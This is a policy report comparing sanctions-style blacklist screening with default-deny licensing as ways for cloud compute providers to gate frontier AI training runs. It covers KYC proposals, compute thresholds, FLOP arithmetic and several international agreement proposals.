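# Blacklist Screening versus Default-Deny Licensing of Frontier AI Training Compute

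## How a blacklist check and a licence check decide a request

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Developers produce them in training runs, in which thousands of specialised chips adjust a model using a very large body of data for weeks or months. Many developers rent those chips from a *compute provider*, a cloud company or data-centre operator that supplies computing power. A government that wants to influence who trains such models can therefore place a check on developers' requests to providers for chips.

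Two kinds of rule could govern that check. Under a *default-allow* rule, the provider accepts a request unless it finds a specific reason to refuse it. Banks work this way when they screen for customers under sanctions. They compare names with a *blacklist*, a published list of parties they must not serve, and serve everyone else. Under a *default-deny* rule, the provider refuses a request unless it finds a specific permission for it. For AI, that permission would be a *licence*, which a public authority grants to a named party for a defined training run. Banks have long experience with blacklist checks, but licence checks for training runs exist mostly in proposals, and their steps are less settled.

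### Where the provider stands and what it can see

Running the check at the provider makes sense only if large runs pass through few providers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons why they do. A frontier run needs up to tens of thousands of AI chips, and with 2024 technology those chips had to be in one place. The building, power and cooling require heavy upfront spending, which favours operators large enough to spread the expense. The industry had therefore consolidated, and few companies could host a frontier run.

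Some developers are their own providers, though, and others have close partnerships with one, as OpenAI had with Microsoft and Anthropic with Amazon and Google. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to cover a company's internal use of its chips, since otherwise a firm could escape the rule by saying that it has no customer. That closes the legal gap, but the company would then be checking itself, and their case for using providers as a checkpoint starts from the worry that self-reporting by AI companies is unreliable.

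A provider can learn who a customer is without opening its files. *Know-your-customer* (KYC) is the duty to establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, suggest collecting a company's proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number, and the names of its directors and board members. For each beneficial owner (in the US definition they use, anyone who has substantial control of the company or holds at least 25% of it), they would also collect aliases, birth date, nationality and an identity number. They expect little difficulty in collecting this information, because companies already give their banks the same documents.

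The provider also knows how much computing the customer uses, because it bills by the chip-hour. Chip-hours convert into *FLOP*, floating-point operations, each of which is one multiplication or addition of two numbers. (FLOP/s, operations per second, measures a chip's speed; FLOP measures the total work.) The conversion is

total FLOP = chips × hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation,

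where utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches on the job. Take round numbers for illustration: 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, running for 90 days. That is 21.6 million chip-hours, and at full speed it comes to about 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP. At 40% utilisation it is about 3.1 × 10^25. So the bill alone gives the provider a ceiling on the size of the run, and basic data on how hard the hardware is working narrows the figure down.

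A *compute threshold* is an amount of computing above which a rule applies. Egan and Heim favour a threshold measured in total FLOP partly because providers can apply it without seeing the customer's data.

A customer who rents a cluster has to specify the number and type of chips and how the network should connect them. These choices tend to differ between training a model and running a finished one for users. The contract also often fixes the total amount of computing in advance, and the provider can ask for a statement of purpose.

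Checking whether that statement is true is harder. Egan and Heim warned in 2023 that both training and large-scale use of models take a lot of computing, so the purpose is not always clear from outside. A year later Heim and colleagues were more optimistic. They thought providers could probably recognise large training runs from data they already hold, though they listed making this robust against evasion as an unsolved problem. They stated more firmly that a provider cannot establish which data went into a model, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without looking at the customer's code and data.

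### A blacklist check, step by step

*Screening* means comparing customers or transactions with a blacklist and investigating possible matches. The fullest descriptions come from finance. One is the *Wolfsberg Guidance on Sanctions Screening* (2019), from the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks. Another is the advice on possible matches from the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the US Treasury office that administers sanctions. OFAC rewrote that advice in September 2026.

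The bank first obtains the lists, either from the authorities or from a vendor that merges and reformats them. OFAC's main list is the List of Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons. The US Commerce Department keeps the Entity List, which matters more for chips because it restricts exports to the organisations on it. Lists change, and a vendor's copy can lag behind the official one, so the bank has to monitor the delay.

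Next it gathers the names to compare. For a customer, these are the customer, its owners and connected parties. For a payment, they are the sender, the recipient and the banks in between. Owners matter because OFAC's 50 Percent Rule treats a company as blocked if blocked persons together own at least half of it, directly or indirectly, even if the company itself is on no list. Collecting only owners with stakes of 25% or more can miss such companies. For example, three blocked persons with 20% each own 60% together, but each falls below the cutoff.

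The software then compares text with text, and accepting only exact matches would miss too much. One entry on OFAC's list spells an Iraqi man's name as both Abdullah Nadhim Luaibi and Abdallah Nazim Luaybi, because Arabic has no single spelling in Latin letters. Exact matching would catch both of those versions but miss a customer who wrote Abdullah Nazim Luaibi, which mixes the two. Misspellings, abbreviations and aliases cause the same problem in any alphabet.

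Screening programs therefore use approximate or "fuzzy" matching, which looks for names close to a listed one. OFAC's free search tool combines character matching and phonetic matching to find names that look or sound like a listed name, according to *How does Sanctions List Search work?* (2021). The tool scores each result, with 100 meaning an exact match and anything lower a potential one. The user chooses the cut-off score. Lowering it brings in more misspelled versions of the listed person's name, but also more people who merely have similar names. Banks may leave out "weak aliases", which are too generic to screen against usefully. The Wolfsberg Group gives the nickname "Ahmed the Tall" as an example.

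A result above the cut-off produces an *alert*, a possible match that a person must clear or confirm. The Wolfsberg Group stresses that an alert alone does not indicate sanctions risk. The reviewer compares the whole list entry with everything known about the customer, including birth date, nationality, passport or registration number, and address. OFAC mentions alerts in which a person's name resembles that of a listed ship. It also cautions that an identical address proves little, since many businesses may share one. If the file doesn't contain enough information to decide, the bank asks the customer for more documents. Once the reviewer can reasonably conclude that the match is wrong, the transaction may proceed.

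If several details agree and nothing rules out the match, the bank checks whether an exemption or licence covers the transaction. If neither does, the bank must either block the property or reject the transaction. Blocking means freezing the property, and blocked money goes into a separate interest-bearing account. The bank rejects a transaction, meaning it does not carry it out, when sanctions forbid the transaction but no blocked person has an interest in it. In both cases the bank reports to OFAC within 10 business days, and OFAC advises keeping a record of how the reviewer reached the decision. The reviewer cannot refer hard cases to OFAC, because it no longer confirms whether a potential match is real.

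Banks screen customers again after opening their accounts, when the lists or the customers' details change. They also keep a record of people they have already cleared, so that the same harmless name does not repeatedly raise alerts. OFAC's *False Hit Lists Guidance* accepts this practice but advises reviewing a cleared customer again when, for example, its ownership changes.

A compute provider could copy nearly all of this, using its KYC files in place of bank records. If it confirmed a match, it would refuse the account or cut off access. Heim and colleagues consider this highly feasible because providers control the hardware and already do it.

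### A licence check, step by step

Heim and colleagues sketch the core of a licence check for training runs. Above a threshold, the provider would withhold computing until the developer proves that it has taken the required steps, such as obtaining an approval. In more detail, the provider would proceed roughly as follows.

1. It estimates the size of the run in FLOP from the order and from what the customer declares.
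2. It compares the estimate with the compute threshold. Below the threshold it serves the customer without a licence, so small jobs stay under default-allow.
3. Above the threshold, it asks the customer for a licence.
4. It confirms with the *licensing authority*, the body that grants, refuses and withdraws licences, that the licence is genuine and still in force.
5. It checks that the holder is the company placing the order, and that the licence covers this run, including its size and dates.
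6. It starts the run if everything fits, and otherwise refuses.
7. While the run continues, it meters the chip-hours against the amount in the licence.

The name comparison in step 5 is much easier than the one a bank performs. An applicant with a licence wants to be matched and will supply its exact registration number, so exact matching is enough. A bank has to judge how similar two names sound, because a sanctioned customer may change the spelling of its name to avoid a match. KYC checks still have to deal with the risk that somebody impersonates a licence holder.

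Steps 1 and 2 now become the difficult ones. With a threshold of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the illustrative run of 10,000 chips for 90 days would need a licence at full speed but not at 40% utilisation, so a workable rule has to specify which figure counts. A threshold can also be based on capacity, regardless of how long the run lasts. According to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a US export rule of November 2026 uses *total processing performance* (TPP), the US export-control measure of a chip's computing power, added up over many chips. The provider can calculate capacity on the day of the order, but a modest cluster can stay under a capacity threshold even if it runs for a very long time.

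Metering is needed because a customer may contract for a small amount of computing and buy more month by month. Egan and Heim therefore want providers to track use continuously and to start the KYC process before the customer reaches the threshold. A customer may also say that it is training several small models when it is training one large one. Heim and colleagues would have the provider compare the declaration with actual use and flag any inconsistency. The provider could then give the customer fewer chips, switch off the workload, or end access and report the case.

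### Where the two rules part

For the same request, a training run above the threshold, the two rules lead the provider to these decisions:

| Who is asking | Blacklist screening (default-allow) | Licensing (default-deny) |
|---|---|---|
| Known bad party: on the blacklist | Refuse and report | Refuse, since it has no licence |
| Known good party: holds a licence, not on the blacklist | Serve | Serve, up to the licensed size |
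| Unknown party: no licence, not on the blacklist | Serve | Refuse until the authority grants a licence |

The two rules differ only in the bottom row, which includes a university laboratory with a new grant, a start-up in its first year, a shell company that a listed party set up last week, and a developer that nobody has yet considered dangerous. Under screening, all of them get their chips, except the shell company if the ownership check exposes it. Under licensing, none of them gets chips until the authority has examined its application. The choice between the rules depends largely on how many of these parties are harmless and how much harm could come from misjudging the others.

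Either rule can make two kinds of error. A *false positive* is an honest request that the rule stops or delays, though banks use the term for the mistaken alert. Under screening, the typical case is a customer who shares a name with a listed person and has to wait while somebody checks a birth date. Under licensing, it is an honest developer who has not applied yet, whose application is pending, or whose run the provider has wrongly estimated as too large.

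A *false negative* is a request that should have been stopped but goes through. Under screening, this happens when a listed party uses a spelling that scores below the cut-off, or hides behind owners the provider never identified. It also happens, through no mistake by the provider, when a dangerous party is on no list. Under licensing, it happens only when the authority licenses the wrong developer or the provider underestimates the size of a run. A developer can cause such an underestimate deliberately by *structuring*, which means splitting one activity into parts that each stay below a threshold.

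This report compares the rules on four points: how many checks each one needs, how many honest customers each one stops, how each one changes the ways people can evade it and their reasons to try, and how much power each one gives to the licensing authority or to the *list-keeper*, the body that decides who is on a blacklist.

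## The case for screening customers and letting the rest through

Under screening, providers serve unknown developers. Defenders accept this, arguing that nearly all such developers are harmless and that a government that can see the largest runs can still stop a bad one, because rented computing is easy to cut off.

### Egan and Heim's scheme

Egan and Heim's 2023 paper developed this position in detail for AI. It started from a gap in US export controls. Since October 2022 the United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips from a cloud provider, and no law required the provider to find out who the company was. In July 2023 a member of Congress introduced a bill to prohibit such rentals to users in China and Macau.

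Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban because they expected US cloud companies and chip makers to lose market share while China concentrated on its own chips or rented elsewhere. They proposed instead that providers run KYC checks on every customer above a compute threshold, report those with a high-risk profile to the government, and refuse companies on the Entity List unless they held an export licence. All other customers would get their chips. The threshold would start at the amount of compute used to train models like GPT-4, which would cover only a handful of models at the time. GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million to train, and they reasoned that anyone spending that much could also afford the paperwork.

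They suggest that a provider deciding whether a customer is high-risk could consider whether:

- the customer is on OFAC's main sanctions list or the Entity List, or export controls already stop it from buying advanced AI chips;
- it has strong links to a country of concern, for instance because it or its owners are based there, its board has significant ties there, its managers hold posts at research institutions there, or large amounts of data flow to or from there;
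- the source of its money is unclear;
- it comes from a country that the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body for anti-money-laundering standards, calls high-risk (in August 2023 these were North Korea, Iran and Myanmar);
- it asks for much more computing than developers typically use for the most advanced models.

Most of these factors can expose a customer who is not on any list, and the last does not depend on the customer's identity. A report does not by itself stop the run. Unclear funding is the only factor for which Egan and Heim mention that the customer might have to explain itself or lose access. That condition is a small element of default-deny in a default-allow scheme.

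Supporters of screening prefer it to a ban mainly because it is more precise. The United States cannot recall a chip after exporting it, control its resale or see what the buyer does with it. A few chips are harmless, but a buyer can gather many into a cluster. When a customer rents chips instead, the provider can cut off access and knows how much computing the customer uses.

Because access is easy to cut off, it is also reasonable to wait before restricting more customers. Heim and Egan argued in a 2023 comment to the Commerce Department, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, that restrictions on whole countries were premature because existing models had not yet proved to be a serious national security risk. US companies would probably build the next generation first, and an October 2023 executive order required them to give the government the results of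 red-teaming, in which testers try to get a model to behave dangerously. Officials would therefore learn of a danger early and could extend the restrictions beyond the Entity List.

Egan and Heim also expected the scheme to affect few customers. They thought most would use either far less compute than the threshold or far more, and few would be near it. Orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually go through a sales team, so providers already know who places them. For other orders, warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold would give the provider time to start its checks.

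This last reason doesn't favour screening over licensing, however, because if only a handful of customers are above the threshold, an authority could also examine each of them for a licence. A high threshold makes either rule easy to administer, but only as long as the government keeps raising it, since Egan and Heim expected the computing used in training to keep doubling every six to twelve months. The argument for waiting does favour screening, but it assumes that somebody will notice the danger in time.

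From 1972 to 1985, US regulators did not enforce the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act, and few banks complied. After a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, reporting rose sharply, and so did customers' efforts to avoid it. Because of this history, Egan and Heim want substantial penalties for deliberate violations and suggest rewarding employees who report them.

### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

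In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer (KYC) rule for cloud companies. It was based on an executive order President Trump signed in January 2021, after the SolarWinds hack of government networks, and on President Biden's AI order of October 2023. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, wrote that the rule was meant to keep foreign hackers off US cloud services, stop Chinese companies from getting around the chip controls, and address wider worries about the safety of advanced AI.

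The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), would require every US company that rents out servers, storage or networks to run a "Customer Identification Program". The company would collect each customer's name, address, means of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and internet addresses. It would also have to identify the owners behind an account and verify the identity of foreign customers and owners. Resellers abroad would have to do the same. The bureau left out national identity numbers, which Egan and Heim had wanted, because it considered checking them unduly burdensome and unnecessary.

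A provider would also have to report to the department when it knows that a deal with a foreign customer could lead to the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not protect itself by avoiding the facts. According to Allison and Triolo, the report would cover the expected computing power, the start and end dates, the model, and the customer's cybersecurity practices, including past breaches. The provider would not need the department's permission, so the run could go ahead.

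Refusals would come through "special measures", which the Secretary of Commerce could impose after an investigation and on reasonable grounds. The Secretary could order providers to close or restrict the accounts of a foreign person with a pattern of malicious cyber use, which amounts to a blacklist. The Secretary could also do this to customers from an entire foreign jurisdiction if a significant number of people there used US cloud services for such activity. That would permit the kind of country-wide ban that Egan and Heim advised against.

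The proposal covers far more accounts than Egan and Heim's scheme because its identity checks apply at any size, but it does not cover large runs by American developers. Providers need not verify American customers but must know which customers are American, so the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, concluded in *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* that they would have to demand proof from US users too. The group also argued that the reports would contain subscriber details that the Stored Communications Act, a US privacy law, forbids providers to disclose without a subpoena or similar legal process. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, shared the rule's aim but expected it to be ineffective in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024).

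Allison and Triolo expected a final rule by the end of 2024, but none came. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in an online collection of AI laws and policies, still describes the rule as proposed and not enacted. President Trump revoked the 2023 AI order in January 2025, as Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* recounts, and this removed the basis for the training reports. The identity checks still have their basis, a national emergency over cyber attacks that dates from 2015. The president extended it in March 2026, according to the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026).

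There is little sign that the department is working on the 2024 proposal. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket* does not mention it among the department's pending, completed or withdrawn rules, though the overview covers only a selection. A draft House bill of January 2026, the U.S. Congress' *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), would order the department to impose such checks, which would hardly be necessary if the proposal were about to take effect. A US export rule of November 2026 requires some customer checks, but of hardware suppliers and foreign data centres, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The proposal's identity checks and training reports have therefore never operated, and nobody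 knows from experience how many dangerous customers they would find.

### Why the default should be to allow

The general argument for default-allow, which would apply to almost any product, is that most people who ask for computing want it for something lawful. Heim and Egan think that most cloud use probably does not involve advanced AI chips, and most customers who do rent such chips have ordinary commercial or scientific reasons. A default-deny rule makes all of them show that their purposes are lawful in order to catch the few whose purposes are not.

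This is persuasive for cloud computing as a whole, but less so for the largest training runs, where there are few customers to inconvenience and a single mistake could do great harm. The trade-off can be put in a formula. Let *p* be the share of large runs that are dangerous, *d* the share of those that a licence check would stop and screening would miss, *H* the harm from one such run, and *c* the cost of the delay to one honest developer. Leaving aside the cost of running each system, licensing does better when

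p × d × H > (1 − p) × c.

Suppose that one run in a hundred is dangerous, that licensing would stop half of the dangerous runs that screening misses, and that delay costs an honest developer $10 million. Licensing then pays for itself if a dangerous run does more than about $2 billion in damage. These inputs are invented, but the calculation shows that the case for licensing depends on how much damage a dangerous run would do, as well as how rare such runs are. Someone who expects hundreds of billions of dollars in damage can agree that 99% of developers are honest and still want licensing.

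Another argument for blacklist screening does not depend on how many customers are honest. To blacklist somebody, a government has to find a reason and act on it. A licensing authority can stop a developer by doing nothing, so a backlog or a staff shortage has the same effect as a refusal. Under a blacklist, the public bears the consequences when officials fail to act. This is a real disadvantage if the risk is high, but it gives the government a motive to act quickly.

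The second argument concerns new activities. A licensing authority has to know in advance what to look for, and with a general-purpose technology it may not. Dean Ball made this argument in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* (April 2026), opposing an agency modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines before they can be sold. Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, wrote that the range of AI risks is so broad that it is hard to imagine a single licensing body dealing with all of them. He also feared the concentration of power in such a body.

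His point is stronger if one compares what each decision requires. A government can refuse a customer for a single reason, such as a link to a foreign army. To approve a training run, it would have to consider hacking, biological weapons, loss of control over autonomous systems and anything else that might go wrong. A licence limited to one or two of these dangers would mostly avoid this objection, but it would miss any danger that nobody thought to include.

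Ball proposes federal transparency rules for the most serious risks, government testing for threats to national security, and a network of private organisations that would inspect the largest developers and verify their safety claims. These measures would provide more information without making anyone wait for permission. The US government also decided against licensing in June 2026, when it issued a modest order on AI and cybersecurity after briefly considering licences for the most powerful models, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*.

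### The view that KYC already goes too far

Some supporters of default-allow also reject KYC. In November 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that because people are normally free to trade without keeping records for the state, a KYC duty is justified only if the following conditions all hold. The transactions must carry a special risk that no other measure can address. Knowing more about customers must help to detect offences, and detection must be precise. Companies must not collect needless information or misuse it. Detection must lead to enforcement, and enforcement must serve the public. Cato thinks several of these conditions fail for AI.

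The evidence for screening comes from banks, which must report every cash transaction above $10,000, even by a customer they have known for decades. Cato puts one year's compliance costs under the Bank Secrecy Act at $59 billion, for 28 million reports on customers and 275 investigations by the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency. That is about 100,000 reports for each investigation, though the ratio overstates the waste because it leaves out investigations by other agencies. But in 1994 Congress told the Treasury to cut cash reports by at least 30%, and in 2001 it found that their volume was again hindering law enforcement.

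Much of Cato's criticism depends on its main example, an AI laboratory that has to monitor the business customers who use its models for cyber work, rather than a cloud company renting out chips. "Cyber-related" work has no clear boundary, so a laboratory afraid of penalties would report every borderline case. A threshold in FLOP is at least numerical, and a few large runs a year would not produce millions of reports. Cato also warns that a thief could use records of customers' cyber tasks to find where each customer is vulnerable, but a compute provider's files would mostly contain names and chip-hours.

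These criticisms apply more to the 2024 proposal than to Egan and Heim's scheme, because the proposal requires identity checks on foreign accounts of every size. Cato itself accepts KYC when a laboratory gives a few partners early access to its most capable systems. Its reasons, that the partners are few and the systems unusually powerful, would also apply to customers above a high compute threshold.

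However, its argument that KYC may "filter for candor, more so than criminality" applies fully to training runs, since honest customers will answer truthfully and criminals will lie. Allison and Triolo note that cloud companies would probably depend on customers' own statements about their safety testing and past breaches, which billing records cannot confirm. Customers may also split their purchases to stay below reporting thresholds, as bank customers do with deposits. Cato would first try higher penalties, better-funded enforcement and stronger cyber defences, and it complains that nobody has tested these properly.

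### Dangerous runs from respectable developers

The main objection to screening is that a list contains only parties that somebody already suspects. In Ball's own example, Anthropic, an AI company known for its attention to safety, announced in 2026 that it had trained a model called Mythos and had chosen not to release it generally because it considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous. Ball reports that some people doubted the claim, but that JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft joined the effort to fix the weaknesses Mythos had found. No sanctions list would have led a provider to refuse Anthropic, and the 2024 proposal would not have required a report, since Anthropic is American.

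Defenders of screening can answer that many licensing systems would have allowed the same run. An authority that judged applicants by reputation and record would presumably have approved Anthropic. Licensing does better only if the authority examines the planned run and has some way to predict what the model will be able to do.

They also propose three remedies of their own. The first is reporting, as an early warning. Ball writes that Mythos was about on trend for a model of its size and computing power. If so, officials would have known roughly what to expect if the developer had reported the size of the run, even if nothing about the developer looked suspicious. Heim and Egan would add a survey every six months of how much computing power US providers sell to each region, so that a sudden rise in smaller orders from China, for example, would stand out.

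But officials also need the power to act on a warning. Egan and Heim would let the government order a provider to pause service to a customer that violates the scheme, but a developer that files accurate papers doesn't violate it. The plan to wait and extend restrictions later also depended partly on the duty to hand over red-teaming results, which ended when the 2023 order did. According to Linklaters, the June 2026 order offers only a voluntary framework for access to advanced models. By then, the risks of AI models had arguably become significant, which was Egan and Heim's condition for moving beyond the Entity List.

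The second remedy is liability, which makes a developer pay for the harm its model causes. Cato's call for higher penalties is close to this, but it concerns people who commit crimes with AI, not developers who make mistakes. Liability should work best on the developers a list misses, since a respectable company has assets and a reputation to lose. It works much less well if the damage could exceed everything the company owns, or if nobody can prove which model contributed to an attack. It also compensates victims only after the harm.

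The third is to add dangerous parties to the list as evidence appears. US officials already threaten to do this. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security warned foreign companies that they could be put on the Entity List for training certain AI models for firms based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The warning covers models that could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports. A rule like this applies to companies that are not yet on any list, and they can see in advance which conduct could get them listed.

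Blacklist screening can come too late. Once a training run ends, the developer has the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and can copy them to other computers, so cutting off access to the training cluster does not take the model away. If a run lasts 90 days and the provider reports it on the first day, officials have 90 days to notice the report, investigate and list the customer. That may be enough time to catch a shell company with traceable owners. Having that time won't help against an American company that has broken no rule, because the Entity List is a tool of export control.

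The replies therefore answer the objection fairly well for foreign customers with something to hide, but poorly for a reputable domestic developer whose run turns out to be dangerous. To stop such a run, the government would need the power to halt training that breaks no rule, based only on a report. If the provider also had to wait for the government's answer before starting the run, that would be a licence check.

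## The case for refusing large runs without a licence

Supporters of licensing argue that people quickly notice a mistaken refusal, while a mistaken acceptance may go unnoticed until the damage is done. Computer security specialists made this argument decades before anyone applied it to AI.

### The argument from computer security

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) sets out eight design principles for systems that control who may read or change stored information. One of them, "fail-safe defaults", applies default-deny to file access.

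"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) recommends denying access by default because mistakes are then easier to notice. Suppose an administrator keeps a list of people who may open a file and forgets somebody who belongs on it. That person is refused and complains, and the administrator corrects the list. If the list instead names the people to keep out and the administrator forgets one of them, that person can open the file and has no reason to report it. Honest users notice nothing, so the mistake can last for years. The paper also argues that the designers of a large system will inevitably overlook some things, and that these are safer closed than open.

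Marcus Ranum, who designed some of the early firewalls (programs that filter a network's traffic), attacked blacklists more bluntly in *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005). The first idea on his list is "Default Permit". Network managers on the early internet blocked a few services they knew to be risky and let everything else through. Whenever somebody found a weakness in another service, the managers had to learn of it and block that service before an attacker arrived. The second idea is "Enumerating Badness", or trying to list every harmful thing. An antivirus program of the time could recognise about 75,000 viruses, and by some estimates between 200 and 700 new threats appeared each month. Ranum had about 30 legitimate programs on his computer. A list of those would have been far shorter, and allowing only them to run would also have stopped viruses that nobody had yet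 discovered.

Ranum's numbers do not carry over to compute providers. Harmful programs outnumbered the useful ones on his computer by about 2,500 to one, but the large majority of cloud customers are honest, so a list of permitted customers would be longer than a blacklist. Above a high compute threshold there are few customers, and the length of the list stops mattering. Ranum also knew what each of his 30 programs was for, while an authority judging a new training run knows much less. Default-deny works well only if whoever grants permission understands what honest users need.

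Saltzer and Schroeder's argument applies better because it concerns which mistakes get noticed. A developer whose run the provider wrongly refused would complain at once, even if reversing the decision took longer. If the provider wrongly served a dangerous developer, it might discover the mistake only after the developer caused harm.

Licensing can fail silently too. Nobody complains when the authority approves a run it should have refused, or when the provider mistakenly puts a large run below the threshold. Nor does anyone complain when the threshold is too high, since every run below it is allowed by default. Licensing does reliably protect against developers and dangers that nobody has thought about.

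### Why a training run might need permission

The main reason to prefer licensing for AI is that the danger may come from the training run rather than the customer. Mythos is an example, since Anthropic was on no blacklist. A licence application can describe the run, including its size, safeguards and planned tests, while a blacklist only identifies parties. The authority can then impose conditions on a developer it trusts.

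The danger may also be unknown beforehand. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, contrast AI with aviation, where engineers can calculate risks from a long record of accidents and known types of failure. Advanced AI has no such record. Developers test models for particular dangerous abilities, but these tests cannot reveal types of failure that nobody has imagined. In Ranum's terms, they are another way of enumerating badness.

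This partly answers Ball's objection that a licensing body could not know in advance what to look for. Whoever keeps a blacklist has the same problem, and under screening, a run goes ahead if they don't know to look for it. But a licensing body that cannot tell a safe run from a dangerous one must still either guess or refuse everyone.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose refusing all training runs above a certain size. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is concerned with the risks of artificial superintelligence, their term for AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. They want governments to halt progress towards such systems, possibly for decades. They mention government licensing as an alternative but think it insufficient, because nobody,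 including a regulator, knows how to make such a system act on human values.

The main argument for default-deny licensing is about irreversible mistakes. Its supporters expect that humanity would probably survive AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological weapons and even wars, but they do not expect it to recover if AI systems became able to take control permanently. A blacklist improves when a party it missed does harm, because officials then add that party to the list and providers refuse it from then on. The list cannot be improved this way after a mistake that leaves nobody able to correct it.

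Scher and colleagues write that many experts see around a 10% chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction, and that society guards against risks hundreds of times less likely, as in the nuclear industry. With harm on that scale, the earlier comparison with the losses from delay favours licensing at almost any probability above zero, which is a reason to be cautious about the argument. The 10% is a judgement about all future AI advances, and the share of present-day runs that could lead to extinction is presumably much smaller. In a 2023 survey that they cite, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, but they were answering on the assumption that AI could already outperform humans at every task.

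If any non-zero probability of danger were enough, the same reasoning would justify refusing very small runs. A case for licensing only large runs therefore needs some reason to think danger grows with size, and people who propose thresholds disagree widely about the size at which it becomes serious.

### What the proposals ban and what they license

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on frontier AI. Four give compute thresholds, and the other four concentrate on how to verify an agreement and leave the threshold unspecified.

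Scher and colleagues propose that a coalition of states led by the United States and China prohibit all training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would need approval from the coalition's authorities for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and the authorities would monitor those runs. Smaller runs would need no approval, and people could keep using existing models.

The coalition would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s (Nvidia AI chips), or the equivalent in other chips, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The round figure of 10^15 FLOP/s per chip used earlier helps explain the limit. At full speed, 16 such chips would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week, but would need about two years to reach 10^24. The owner of a small cluster could therefore break the approval rule quite easily, but could hardly reach the size that the agreement bans.

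The ceiling is low by the standards of 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24, so the agreement would forbid repeating either run. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows at what size training becomes especially dangerous, and they think setting the threshold too high is much worse than setting it too low. They would also restrict some AI research, because they expect better algorithms to produce more capable models from the same amount of computing.

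Andrea Miotti and colleagues, in *A Narrow Path* (2025), and Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), would both require an authority's approval before training and licences for developers or users, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's classification. Miotti and colleagues would also require know-your-customer checks by compute providers, and a licence for modifying a model in ways that increase its capabilities, however much compute the modification uses.

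Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a "Compute Pause Button", a global system that would stop training above a threshold. Governments could do this by restricting who gets chips or by building limits into the hardware. The paper mentions 10^25 FLOP as a figure that other regulatory proposals use to trigger closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap, who also worked on that paper, and Barten record the figure as a prohibition.

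The thresholds, as Koopmanschap and Barten collected them, are as follows. Post-training means further training of a model after its main run.

| Proposal | Prohibited: runs above | Prohibited: clusters above | Licensed or monitored: runs above | Licensed or monitored: clusters above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 FLOP in post-training | No figure | 10^22 FLOP | 16 H100s |
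| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP; any post-training that increases capabilities | 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP/s |

In the last two columns, Koopmanschap and Barten describe the regimes proposed by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre as licensing, and the one proposed by Scher and colleagues as monitoring. But Scher and colleagues also require approval in advance, so their regime is in practice a licensing one.

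The proposals differ widely on the earlier example of 10,000 chips running for 90 days, which is roughly 3 to 8 × 10^25 FLOP depending on utilisation. Scher and colleagues and Al Ramiah and colleagues would prohibit the run, while Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre would let the developer apply for a licence. The cluster's speed is 10^19 FLOP/s, exactly the limit that Miotti and colleagues set, so adding one chip would make it illegal under their proposal.

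The two licensing proposals also differ more than their run sizes suggest, because they set different speed limits. At full speed, a cluster at Aguirre's limit could reach 10^27 FLOP in about 116 days. A cluster at Miotti and colleagues' limit would need more than three years, so developers would rarely come near the size at which the ban on runs applies.

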